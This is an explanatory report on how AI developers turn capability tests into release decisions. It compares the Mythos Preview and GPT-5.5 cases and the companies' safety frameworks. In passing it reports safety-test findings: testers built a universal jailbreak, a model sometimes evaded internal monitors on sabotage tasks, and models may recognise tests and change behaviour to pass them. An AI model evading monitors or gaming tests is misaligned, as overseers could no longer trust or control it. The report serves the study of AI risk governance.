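# Same capability test, different release decisions: how AI developers judge acceptable risk

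## What does a capability test settle, and what does it leave to the developer?

Developers of advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test new models before release, partly to find out whether they could help someone break into computer networks or build a biological weapon. Government institutes and private organisations run similar tests. The results are evidence of what a model can do, but the developer currently judges for itself how much harm would follow if the public could use the model, and how much harm is too much.

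Companies can make different release decisions about models with similar test results. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to vetted partners, while OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available, although the two models had done about equally well on tests of hacking ability. This doesn't mean that either company misread its results, because a developer has to make several judgments before releasing a model, and the test score settles only the first.

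### Who tests the models

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024), in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, described four techniques:

- Automated assessments put a large set of questions to the model. The institute's own set of 101 microbiology questions showed accuracy rising from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.
- In red-teaming, experts in a field spend time with the model, trying to draw out dangerous abilities and to break its safeguards.
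- Human uplift studies compare what people can do with the model to what they can do with existing tools such as internet search. Uplift is the improvement.
- Agent evaluations give the model tools, such as a web browser, and a longer task to carry out by itself.

A model can score high on one kind of test and not on another. In its early work, the institute found that language models often gave users about the same level of information as web search. Models sometimes did better because they could coach a user through a problem, but they were also wrong often enough that they might set a novice back.

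Developers run such tests in-house, and two government bodies test many of the same companies' models. One is the British institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The other, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and tests models before release by voluntary agreement. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026), CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and developers frequently gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing those versions is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but it doesn't show how well the finished product's safeguards would hold.

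The two bodies differ in funding and in how openly they publish. AISI reports funding of £66 million a year. CAISI, now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has $10 million, and the Associated Press reported in November 2026 that it had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News). AISI was still publishing findings on named models, according to its list of posts, which runs to October 2026.

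Private evaluators include METR, which studies what AI systems can do on their own, and SecureBio, which tests their biological abilities. They depend on developers for access and time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. Several evaluators have adopted a standard stating that they often need 20 business days or more.

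None of these testers approves a release. The British institute wrote in 2024 that it was "not a regulator", did not aim to designate any system as safe, and was not responsible for developers' release decisions. In the United States, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary government access to new models. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, quotes the clause that rules out reading the order as a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Review was still voluntary in mid-November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* (2026) reports that a member of Congress was then pressing for a law to make it compulsory.

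### From a score to a decision

Suppose the same tester runs the same test on two companies' models, and each model completes a simulated attack on a corporate network in six out of ten attempts. Each company must then use that result to decide whether to release its model.

| Step | Question | Does the shared test settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Score | How often did the model complete the task? | Yes, for this task and set-up |
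| Ability | What could it do outside the test? | Partly |
| Misuse | Who would use it to do harm, and how? | Very little |
| Safeguards | How often would they stop such a person? | No |
| Residual risk | How much harm is still likely? | No |
| Acceptability | Is that too much? | No |

Even judging a model's ability from its test score requires inference. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the specific setting of the test. If a simulated network has nobody watching for intruders, six out of ten overstates how well the model would do against a real company. The score could also understate the model's ability, because a tester with more time or better tools might have got eight out of ten from it. Some evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and change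 their behaviour to pass them. A shared test reduces disagreement about what a model can do, and more testing would reduce it further.

Developers must also judge who would misuse the ability. In what they call threat modelling, they set out which attackers might want the model, what those attackers currently lack, and how the model could help them cause serious harm. One company may focus on unskilled criminals, who can't yet carry out a working attack, while the other focuses on state hacking teams, who can already do most of what the model can. The two companies would then forecast very different levels of harm from the same ability, and there is little history to show which forecast is right. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, acknowledges in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that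 such estimates are mostly qualitative, and that developers who do give numbers often get them by consulting experts.

Safeguards are the measures that reduce harm from a capable model. They include training the model to refuse, classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests), monitoring users, and vetting who gets access. Each company builds its own, so a result for one company's safeguards does not carry over to the other's. Testers can examine safeguards too, but this is a separate test from the one that produced the six out of ten. In its early work, the British institute broke through the safeguards of then-current models immediately with basic prompting, and its more sophisticated methods took only a couple of hours.

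Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts it with inherent risk, the level before any safeguards. Small disagreements about how well safeguards work lead to large differences in estimated residual risk. If 1,000 people a year would try to use the model for a serious attack, safeguards that stop 99% of them leave ten, and safeguards that stop 90% leave 100.

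Even if the two companies agree on everything so far, including the ten attempts, one of them can still think ten is too many. The ability that helps an attacker find a weakness in a network also helps the network's owner find and repair it, so the company has to weigh the ten attempts against that benefit. No measurement of the model can determine how much benefit would justify the risk. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, holds that the question of how much risk is acceptable goes beyond technical considerations, and that the final answer needs public debate and suitable governance. In the meantime, its members decide for themselves how much risk to accept.

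### Thresholds, tolerance and baselines

Developers try to settle some of this in advance by setting thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. One example is the ability to give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. Aviation regulators set this kind of limit when they cap the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

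A risk threshold would be far more useful for comparing two release decisions, because it comes close to answering the last question in the table. But AI developers have mostly chosen capability thresholds. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), companies did not seem to use risk thresholds at all when deciding what to release, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes capability thresholds as still the usual method two years later. This is because, as the industry body explains in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), capability is easier to measure than risk, and AI has no long record of accidents from which to calculate failure rates. The same brief acknowledges that a capability threshold alone may miss how people would actually use the system.

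Risk tolerance is the amount of risk a developer accepts in practice, even if it has never written that amount down. A developer that publishes only capability thresholds has not stated its risk tolerance. Outsiders have to infer it from what the developer releases, and they can't do so reliably because they seldom know what the developer believed about its safeguards.

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what is already possible, so its size depends on what the developer counts as "already possible". Suppose there were 50 serious cyberattacks a year before AI models could help with them, 80 with today's public models, and 85 after a new model is released. The new model adds five attacks compared with today's models, but brings the total increase from the original 50 to 35. If each company considers only the attacks its own model adds, each can approve its release while the total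 keeps rising. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". Using a baseline from a fixed past date avoids the problem, but the Forum objects that a company doing so could be at a disadvantage if its rivals proceeded with weaker safeguards.

### Safety frameworks and their two kinds of threshold

A developer sets out its thresholds in its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. The first frameworks appeared in late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. METR published a primer on the idea at about the same time. In May 2024, around the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies announced they would write similar frameworks, and by June 2025 more than a dozen had published one.

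The underlying idea is the if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky helped develop in 2023 and explained in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place or delay the model. The idea appealed because people who disagreed about whether dangerous models were close could still agree on what to do if one arrived.

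Karnofsky's main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. If a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a "substantial chance" of producing and releasing such a weapon, the developer may deploy the model only where a determined person would "reliably fail" to get that advice, and may store the model only where terrorists would be "highly unlikely" to obtain it. Karnofsky meant this as an illustration and said that a real commitment would need more detail. Still, anyone applying it has to decide how large a chance is "substantial" and how often attempts must fail to count as "reliably" failing, so two careful companies could adopt the same wording and interpret it quite differently.

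The Frontier Model Forum has a separate term for each part of such a commitment. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the developer released the model without further safeguards. Meta's example is "PhD level proficiency in biology", in a scenario where that proficiency would help someone make a biological weapon. If a model crosses this threshold, the developer must examine it more closely and probably strengthen its safeguards, though crossing it does not mean that harm will follow. An "acceptable deployment threshold" is the standard that the model, with its safeguards, must then meet before release.

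Capability tests bear directly on the enabling threshold. If two developers draw that line in the same place and the same test shows that their models have crossed it, they have little room to disagree about the result. The deployment threshold is defined much more loosely. In the frameworks as they stood in mid-2025, OpenAI asked whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, which leaves whoever applies those words to decide how much is sufficient.

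### The range of release options

Developers usually have more options than releasing a model or not. They can make it generally available to free and paying users. They can also release it generally with some abilities blocked, so that it answers ordinary programming questions but declines to attack a network. Under vetted access, the developer picks partners, such as companies that defend critical infrastructure, and may give them abilities that the public does not get. The developer can also withhold the model altogether. Some of the advanced models that CAISI had tested by May 2026 were still unreleased.

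In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and anyone can then run a copy. The Chinese company Z.ai did this with GLM-5.2 in June 2026, according to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Karnofsky points out that anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The developer also cannot recall the copies, so it cannot correct a misjudgment about residual risk by withdrawing the model, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers.

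The form of release also affects the risk. A model that is too dangerous to publish as open weights may be acceptable for fifty vetted partners, and Meta's framework accordingly rated a model's risk for the particular form of release Meta was considering. A developer with weak classifiers might restrict its model to partners, while a developer with strong ones releases an equally capable model to everyone, and the two could end up with the same residual risk. Opposite release decisions on the same score therefore do not prove that one company tolerates more risk than the other, unless we also know what each believed about its likely attackers and its safeguards.

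## What happened when two models tested alike and only one was released?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later. Both companies published long accounts of their tests and reasons, so we can check how similar their evidence was and which explanations fit their opposite decisions.

### The two decisions

Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February. They found that it could discover serious flaws in widely used software and write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), mostly without human guidance. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's own developers) in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for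 its security, for 27 years.

This ability is as useful to attackers as to defenders, so Anthropic gave the model only to organisations that would use it for defence, through Project Glasswing. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, joined at the start, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits.

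The partners received the model without blocks on hacking. Anthropic explained in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview that it would use classifiers to monitor for misuse but would not block any exchanges, because the partners needed the model's hacking abilities for their work. For a future public model, Anthropic planned to block clearly malicious uses, such as writing computer worms, and in many or most cases the riskier uses common to attackers and defenders.

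OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April with such blocks already in place. It rated the model "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, below the top rating of "Critical". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes several safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model checks the responses and blocks dangerous ones. OpenAI can also investigate and ban accounts. Its internal safety advisory group concluded that these measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

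OpenAI also held some abilities back from the public. Only members of Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for verified security professionals, could use GPT-5.5 for large-scale automated searches for flaws, or for combining several flaws into one attack. Both companies therefore meant to reserve the most dangerous hacking abilities for people they had vetted. But the public could still use GPT-5.5 for programming, research or office work, and could not use Mythos Preview at all.

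### What the shared tests found

AISI gave both models two kinds of test. The first is a set of 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. In each, the model must find a weakness in a small, self-contained system and use it to retrieve hidden text. The tasks measure separate skills, such as analysing an unfamiliar program. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, a news summary of AISI's findings, reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on the expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%.

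The gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on the expert tasks is well within the margin of error. In its system card, OpenAI reported an earlier AISI score for GPT-5.5 on these tasks of 66.7%, plus or minus about 16 points. The published percentages are consistent with 21 tasks tried five times each, which would mean GPT-5.5 succeeded in 75 of 105 attempts and Mythos Preview in 72.

The second kind of test measures whether a model can keep a long attack going. AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts without any login details and must complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and that it did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps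 on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The simulated network has no defenders, and the test does not penalise the model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once given access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI reached a similar but more tentative conclusion about GPT-5.5.

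AISI updated its results in May, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, so several different counts of completed attacks are in circulation:

| Where the figures appear | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, first report on Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | not included |
| OpenAI, system card of 23 April | 3 of 10 (given as the best result so far) | 1 of 10 |
| The Decoder, on AISI's GPT-5.5 report | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
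| AISI, May update | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Mythos Preview's count doubled because AISI had received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development. The newer checkpoint also completed AISI's other simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that simulation before, and GPT-5.5 had failed at it.

It is less clear why GPT-5.5's count rose from one to two and then to three. The first figure comes from testing before the launch and the other two from later reports, but AISI's update mentions a newer checkpoint only for Mythos Preview. Further attempts or a change in the set-up could explain the rise. Comparing the six completions from May with the single completion from April would still be a mistake, because only the May figure includes later improvements.

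Ten attempts are also too few to show which of two strong models is better. If two equally able models made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, chance alone would produce a split of six to three or wider about 37% of the time. The corporate network test therefore can't establish that Mythos Preview was the better model, although the model's success on the industrial simulation is further evidence that it was.

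The US government's testers at CAISI also examined GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's system card, they observed a "marginal increase" in ability over GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model, at tasks such as finding flaws, exploiting them and choosing targets. This gives OpenAI's decision some support, because it suggests the marginal risk was small. But a comparison with an earlier OpenAI model doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 was more or less capable than Mythos Preview. AISI's results also suggest a larger increase, since neither GPT-5.3-Codex nor its successor GPT-5.4 had ever completed the simulated attack.

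### How similar was the evidence?

The near-tie on the expert tasks came from an older checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later collected the public results in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It distinguished an early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, from the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April. People who said the models were equal were right about the early version, but Anthropic's release decision concerned the stronger one.

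Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into a single index. The version of Mythos Preview that went to partners was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% range of three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). These estimates are rough and their ranges overlap, but Epoch AI still judged Mythos Preview much better at developing exploits. Both models scored near the maximum on many of the older tests, so the difference became visible on newer, harder ones.

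However, the two models scored similarly on some demanding tests. In one, from the security company Irregular, a model has to carry out long attacks from start to finish. Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.5 in 26%, and Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that results from different developers were comparable. The size of the gap between the models therefore depends on which part of an attack a test measures.

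The companies also had evidence from their own work on real software. Anthropic knew that Mythos Preview had found zero-days and turned flaws into exploits far more often than earlier models did. Claude Opus 4.6 had exploited flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then built a formal test from those flaws, and Mythos Preview succeeded reliably. The test left out some of the browser's normal defences, so it overstates how easily the model could attack a Firefox user.

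OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 for the same ability by having it work for days at a time on widely used, well-protected software, including browsers. GPT-5.5 found promising flaws and sometimes gained partial control of the program it was attacking, but it never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI said the model's main weakness was judging which leads to pursue and how to turn a crash into something an attacker could use. It treated these results as evidence that the model had not reached "Critical", a rating that depends largely on building such exploits without human help. By that definition, the model Anthropic described looks closer to "Critical" than GPT-5.5 does.

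This comparison calls for caution because each company tested its own model, on different software and with different amounts of computing. Outside testers also found that an early version of Mythos Preview could not discover any new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, a sealed environment for running programs safely.

Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them, is harder to establish. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given defenders a great deal of free computing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same amount of computing. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that its maintainers had already examined with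 several AI tools.

On the other hand, by 22 May reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in severity, and about 91% were real and 62% deserved a high or critical rating. Anthropic did a few of the reviews, and six independent security firms did the rest. Although the model rated some flaws too highly, Anthropic had good reason to think it could find many dangerous ones.

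### Why did the companies decide differently?

Anthropic's safety framework did not require it to withhold the model. In a footnote to the system card, the company wrote that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, it assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and the automation of AI research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It covered hacking in a separate chapter.

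The footnote shows that a developer can make its most restrictive decision outside its own framework. Someone who had read Anthropic's policy and seen all its test results could not have worked out from the policy that the company would withhold the model. OpenAI followed its framework, which required safeguards for a model rated "High", but an internal group still had to use its discretion to judge whether those safeguards were good enough, and it decided they were.

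Anthropic said it was waiting because its safeguards weren't ready. It wrote in April that before a general release it needed to develop ways to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and that it would try them first on a less capable model. OpenAI had already developed and adjusted its blocking system over three previous models. That difference alone could explain the opposite decisions.

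But it is unclear how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. In six hours, AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak, a single technique that got GPT-5.5 to answer every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI couldn't check the final set-up because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reported that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak that its other outside testers had found and verified. That is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI released the model without AISI's confirmation that the changes had fixed the most serious known failure.

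In *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for models as capable as Mythos Preview. It also wrote that other companies would "soon" develop such models, so it apparently did not count GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released a month earlier, as one of them. The statement about safeguards may therefore not be a criticism of that release. If GPT-5.5 was less able to build exploits, it could have reached the same residual risk with weaker safeguards.

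Anthropic also wanted to give defenders a head start, so that they could repair flaws before attackers used them. Its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by 22 May, but repairs were much slower than discoveries. Open-source maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down. A head start is a good reason to let defenders in first, but it doesn't fully explain the difference between the companies, because OpenAI was also trying to help defenders through its trusted-access programme. OpenAI was relying on being able to block attackers while everyone else used the model.

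Some critics suspected a more commercial motive. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic might lack the computing capacity to serve the model to everyone, but offered no evidence. Once their free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (small chunks of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Such high prices could reflect a shortage of computing capacity, but they could also reflect a valuable product with few rivals. Both companies had money at stake in their decisions, and they would be unlikely to admit in their safety documents that it had influenced them. We can't rule out a commercial motive, but there is little evidence for one.

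The best-supported explanation is that the companies had different evidence and safeguards. Anthropic had seen stronger signs of danger in its model and did not yet have a blocking system it trusted, while OpenAI had seen its model fail at the most dangerous task and believed its blocks would work. OpenAI may also have been willing to accept more risk. The best evidence of this is that it released its model without AISI's confirmation. But neither company said how much harm it expected or would have accepted, so the case can't show how much their risk tolerances differed.

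### How both companies came to offer two versions

Anthropic released a model of this class to the public two months after withholding Mythos Preview. It first widened Project Glasswing, announcing in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) on 2 June that it was adding about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. A week later it launched two products built on the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, initially in collaboration with the US government.

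The two models differ in their safeguards, which Anthropic lifted in some areas for Mythos 5. When someone asks Fable 5 for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry, it passes the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete those high-risk requests. Unlike a simple refusal, this arrangement still provides an answer when the filter catches a harmless question by mistake. However, it depends on the filter recognising dangerous requests, because Fable 5 answers any that the filter misses.

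The later release fits Anthropic's account of its April decision. Mythos 5 was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so Anthropic was now offering the public a filtered model at least as capable as the one it had withheld. A fixed objection to public access at that level of ability would not explain both decisions. A shortage of computing capacity might, but only if Anthropic had found enough new capacity in the two months between them.

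OpenAI moved towards a similar arrangement, but it started with a public model and a programme for verified professionals, then added more specialised access under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue suits most defenders, who need to find flaws, analyse malicious software and check repairs. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for cybersecurity, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses fewer high-risk requests than the public GPT-5.6 Sol.

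OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said the company could not rule out a "Critical" rating for its next major model, Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) confirmed the rating. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into complete working exploits, which GPT-5.5 had failed to do in April.

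OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public two days later despite its "Critical" rating. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, which it now judged sufficient. It initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to include Daybreak Blue customers later. In April, OpenAI had cited GPT-5.5's failure to build a full exploit as evidence that the model fell below "Critical". By September, it had a model that could build one, and it relied far more on safeguards to justify release.

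Those safeguards had improved but were still incomplete. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the models' training, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden cyber requests, compared to 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That left OpenAI's separate classifiers to catch the roughly one in twelve requests that Astra didn't refuse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra's written reasoning had become less reliable for monitoring it. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

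Blocking also hinders defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to repair their systems. An unvetted small company gets the restricted model, even though it may have as much to fear from attackers as a large bank. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and planned to adjust them.

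Both companies have since expanded their restricted-access programs. On 6 October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, each with fewer blocks than the public gets, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. On 5 November, OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws. OpenAI rated this model "Critical" too. According to the Singapore broadcaster CNA, OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. OpenAI planned to extend access to all approved Daybreak Red customers over the following weeks.

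## How do the developers' written thresholds differ?

By November 2026, OpenAI had released several models that it rated "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework, for hacking ability. Another developer might have given the same models a different label or none, because each company chooses which dangers to list and how to define the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

The "Critical" rating comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because the company's models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, said the company was strengthening its safeguards because of early evidence that Astra might be "Critical" and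 because an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The new framework does not seem to have appeared by 18 November. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for documenting the safety of its training runs. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) still sorts models by the old "High" and "Critical" levels.

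The other four documents are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (third version, February 2026), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) and the Risk Management Framework (August 2025) of xAI, which makes Grok. Developers revise these documents often, so the comparison holds only for the versions dated here. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have changed theirs since.

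| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Biology and chemistry, cyber, AI self-improvement | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned models, automated research | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber, manipulation, AI research | Cyber, chemical and biological weapons | Malicious use, loss of control |
| Harm that counts | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | "Catastrophic", without one figure for all risks | "Severe scale", without a figure | "Catastrophic", without a figure | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion |
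| Baseline for uplift | Tools of 2021 for biology | No fixed year | No fixed year | Existing tools and resources | Main test measures answers, not uplift |
| What crossing triggers | Safeguards before release; at "Critical", during development too | Published risk analysis and mitigations | A safety case before release | No release until risk falls; at the top level, a halt | Filters and a limit on harmful answers |
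| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal group | Company leaders | Internal governance bodies | Senior leaders | Company staff |
| Main discretion | Are the safeguards sufficient? | Is the remaining risk low enough? | Is the safety case adequate? | How much does the model help? | Which requests should the test include? |

### Which dangers get a threshold

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all have formal thresholds for hacking ability, but Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has none. Anthropic therefore left hacking out when it assessed Mythos Preview under that policy, even though hacking was the main reason for withholding the model. Anthropic does cover hacking in its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document written to meet legal requirements.

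OpenAI uses five criteria to decide whether a danger gets a threshold. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that people couldn't already cause it with older tools. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria can exclude dangers that most people would consider serious. For example, OpenAI expects to track nuclear weapons only as a subject for research, partly because too much of the relevant knowledge is classified for anyone to study the risk fully in the open.

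OpenAI left persuasion out of its framework because it decided that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. It handles political manipulation through its usage policies instead. Google DeepMind added a separate threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The same test of a model's persuasive ability could therefore trigger a formal review at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI.

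The two companies with the most detailed thresholds for AI research, Anthropic and OpenAI, also set them at different points. Anthropic's threshold is met when AI has compressed two years of progress into one. OpenAI's top level, "Critical", requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. AI that doubled the speed of a company's research would cross Anthropic's threshold but could remain well short of OpenAI's.

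OpenAI also has a lower threshold, called "High". A model reaches it in self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model at that level that the company released. For self-improvement, "High" requires only stronger security controls. In biology, it also requires safeguards against misuse before release, so an outsider can't tell from the label alone what the developer has to do.

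### How much harm counts, and compared with what

OpenAI has two definitions of serious harm. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in 2026 to comply with laws in California and the European Union, covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would exceed only the second framework's financial threshold.

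OpenAI's two documents define dangerous capabilities in almost the same words, even though their dollar thresholds for harm differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The second of three biology levels in the governance framework repeats the definition of "High", and the third repeats "Critical". The same is largely true for hacking.

This is possible because OpenAI does not calculate the thresholds from the harm figures. Its experts describe a capability they believe could lead to serious harm, and either figure is compatible with that description. A developer that publishes a number of deaths tells readers what kind of disaster it has in mind, but not how likely that disaster must be before it will hold back a model.

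The choice of baseline can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. For biology, OpenAI compares the help a person gets from a model with the help they would get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, which excludes today's chatbots. If a new model is no more helpful than its predecessor, but both are far more helpful than the 2021 tools, the new model still crosses the threshold. A developer that used the predecessor as its baseline would find no uplift.

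OpenAI uses the fixed 2021 baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous. But when its advisory group judges whether the safeguards are good enough for release, it also considers the risk that other developers' models already create. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, after a rival releases a model.

Meta requires that a threatened outcome be one people could not achieve with existing tools and resources. OpenAI credits Meta's framework as one source of its own criteria. xAI's main test for malicious use measures how often the model answers dangerous requests, so it does not depend on a baseline in the same way.

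### What happens after a model crosses the line

Before OpenAI releases a model that reaches its "High" threshold, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must have such safeguards during development as well, whether or not it plans a release. The table of thresholds also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

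This wording suggests that OpenAI would work out what a "Critical" standard requires before continuing, though it does not permanently ban the release of a Critical model. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. Astra reached it in September 2026, and OpenAI does not seem to have updated the framework first.

In August, OpenAI announced isolated test environments, better protection for the model's weights, and monitoring of Astra's actions during training and evaluation. It can argue that these measures, together with those it added before release, served in place of a Critical standard. But the 2025 framework contains no such standard, so OpenAI had to define which safeguards were sufficient at about the same time as it decided that it had them, and outsiders have no earlier text to check them against.

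Anthropic's policy relies more on published analysis. The company regularly issues Risk Reports on its models. If it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must explain how the new model changes the analysis. This requirement applied to Mythos Preview because it was much more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, whether or not it crossed a particular danger threshold. Readers can examine the reasons in the explanation, but it does not specify in advance what finding would prevent a release.

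Google DeepMind requires a safety case once a model reaches one of its critical capability levels. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Meta's 2025 text appears stricter. If a model offers "significant uplift" towards a catastrophic scenario, Meta keeps it in-house until mitigations reduce the risk to a moderate level. If the model would "uniquely enable" the scenario, Meta stops development.

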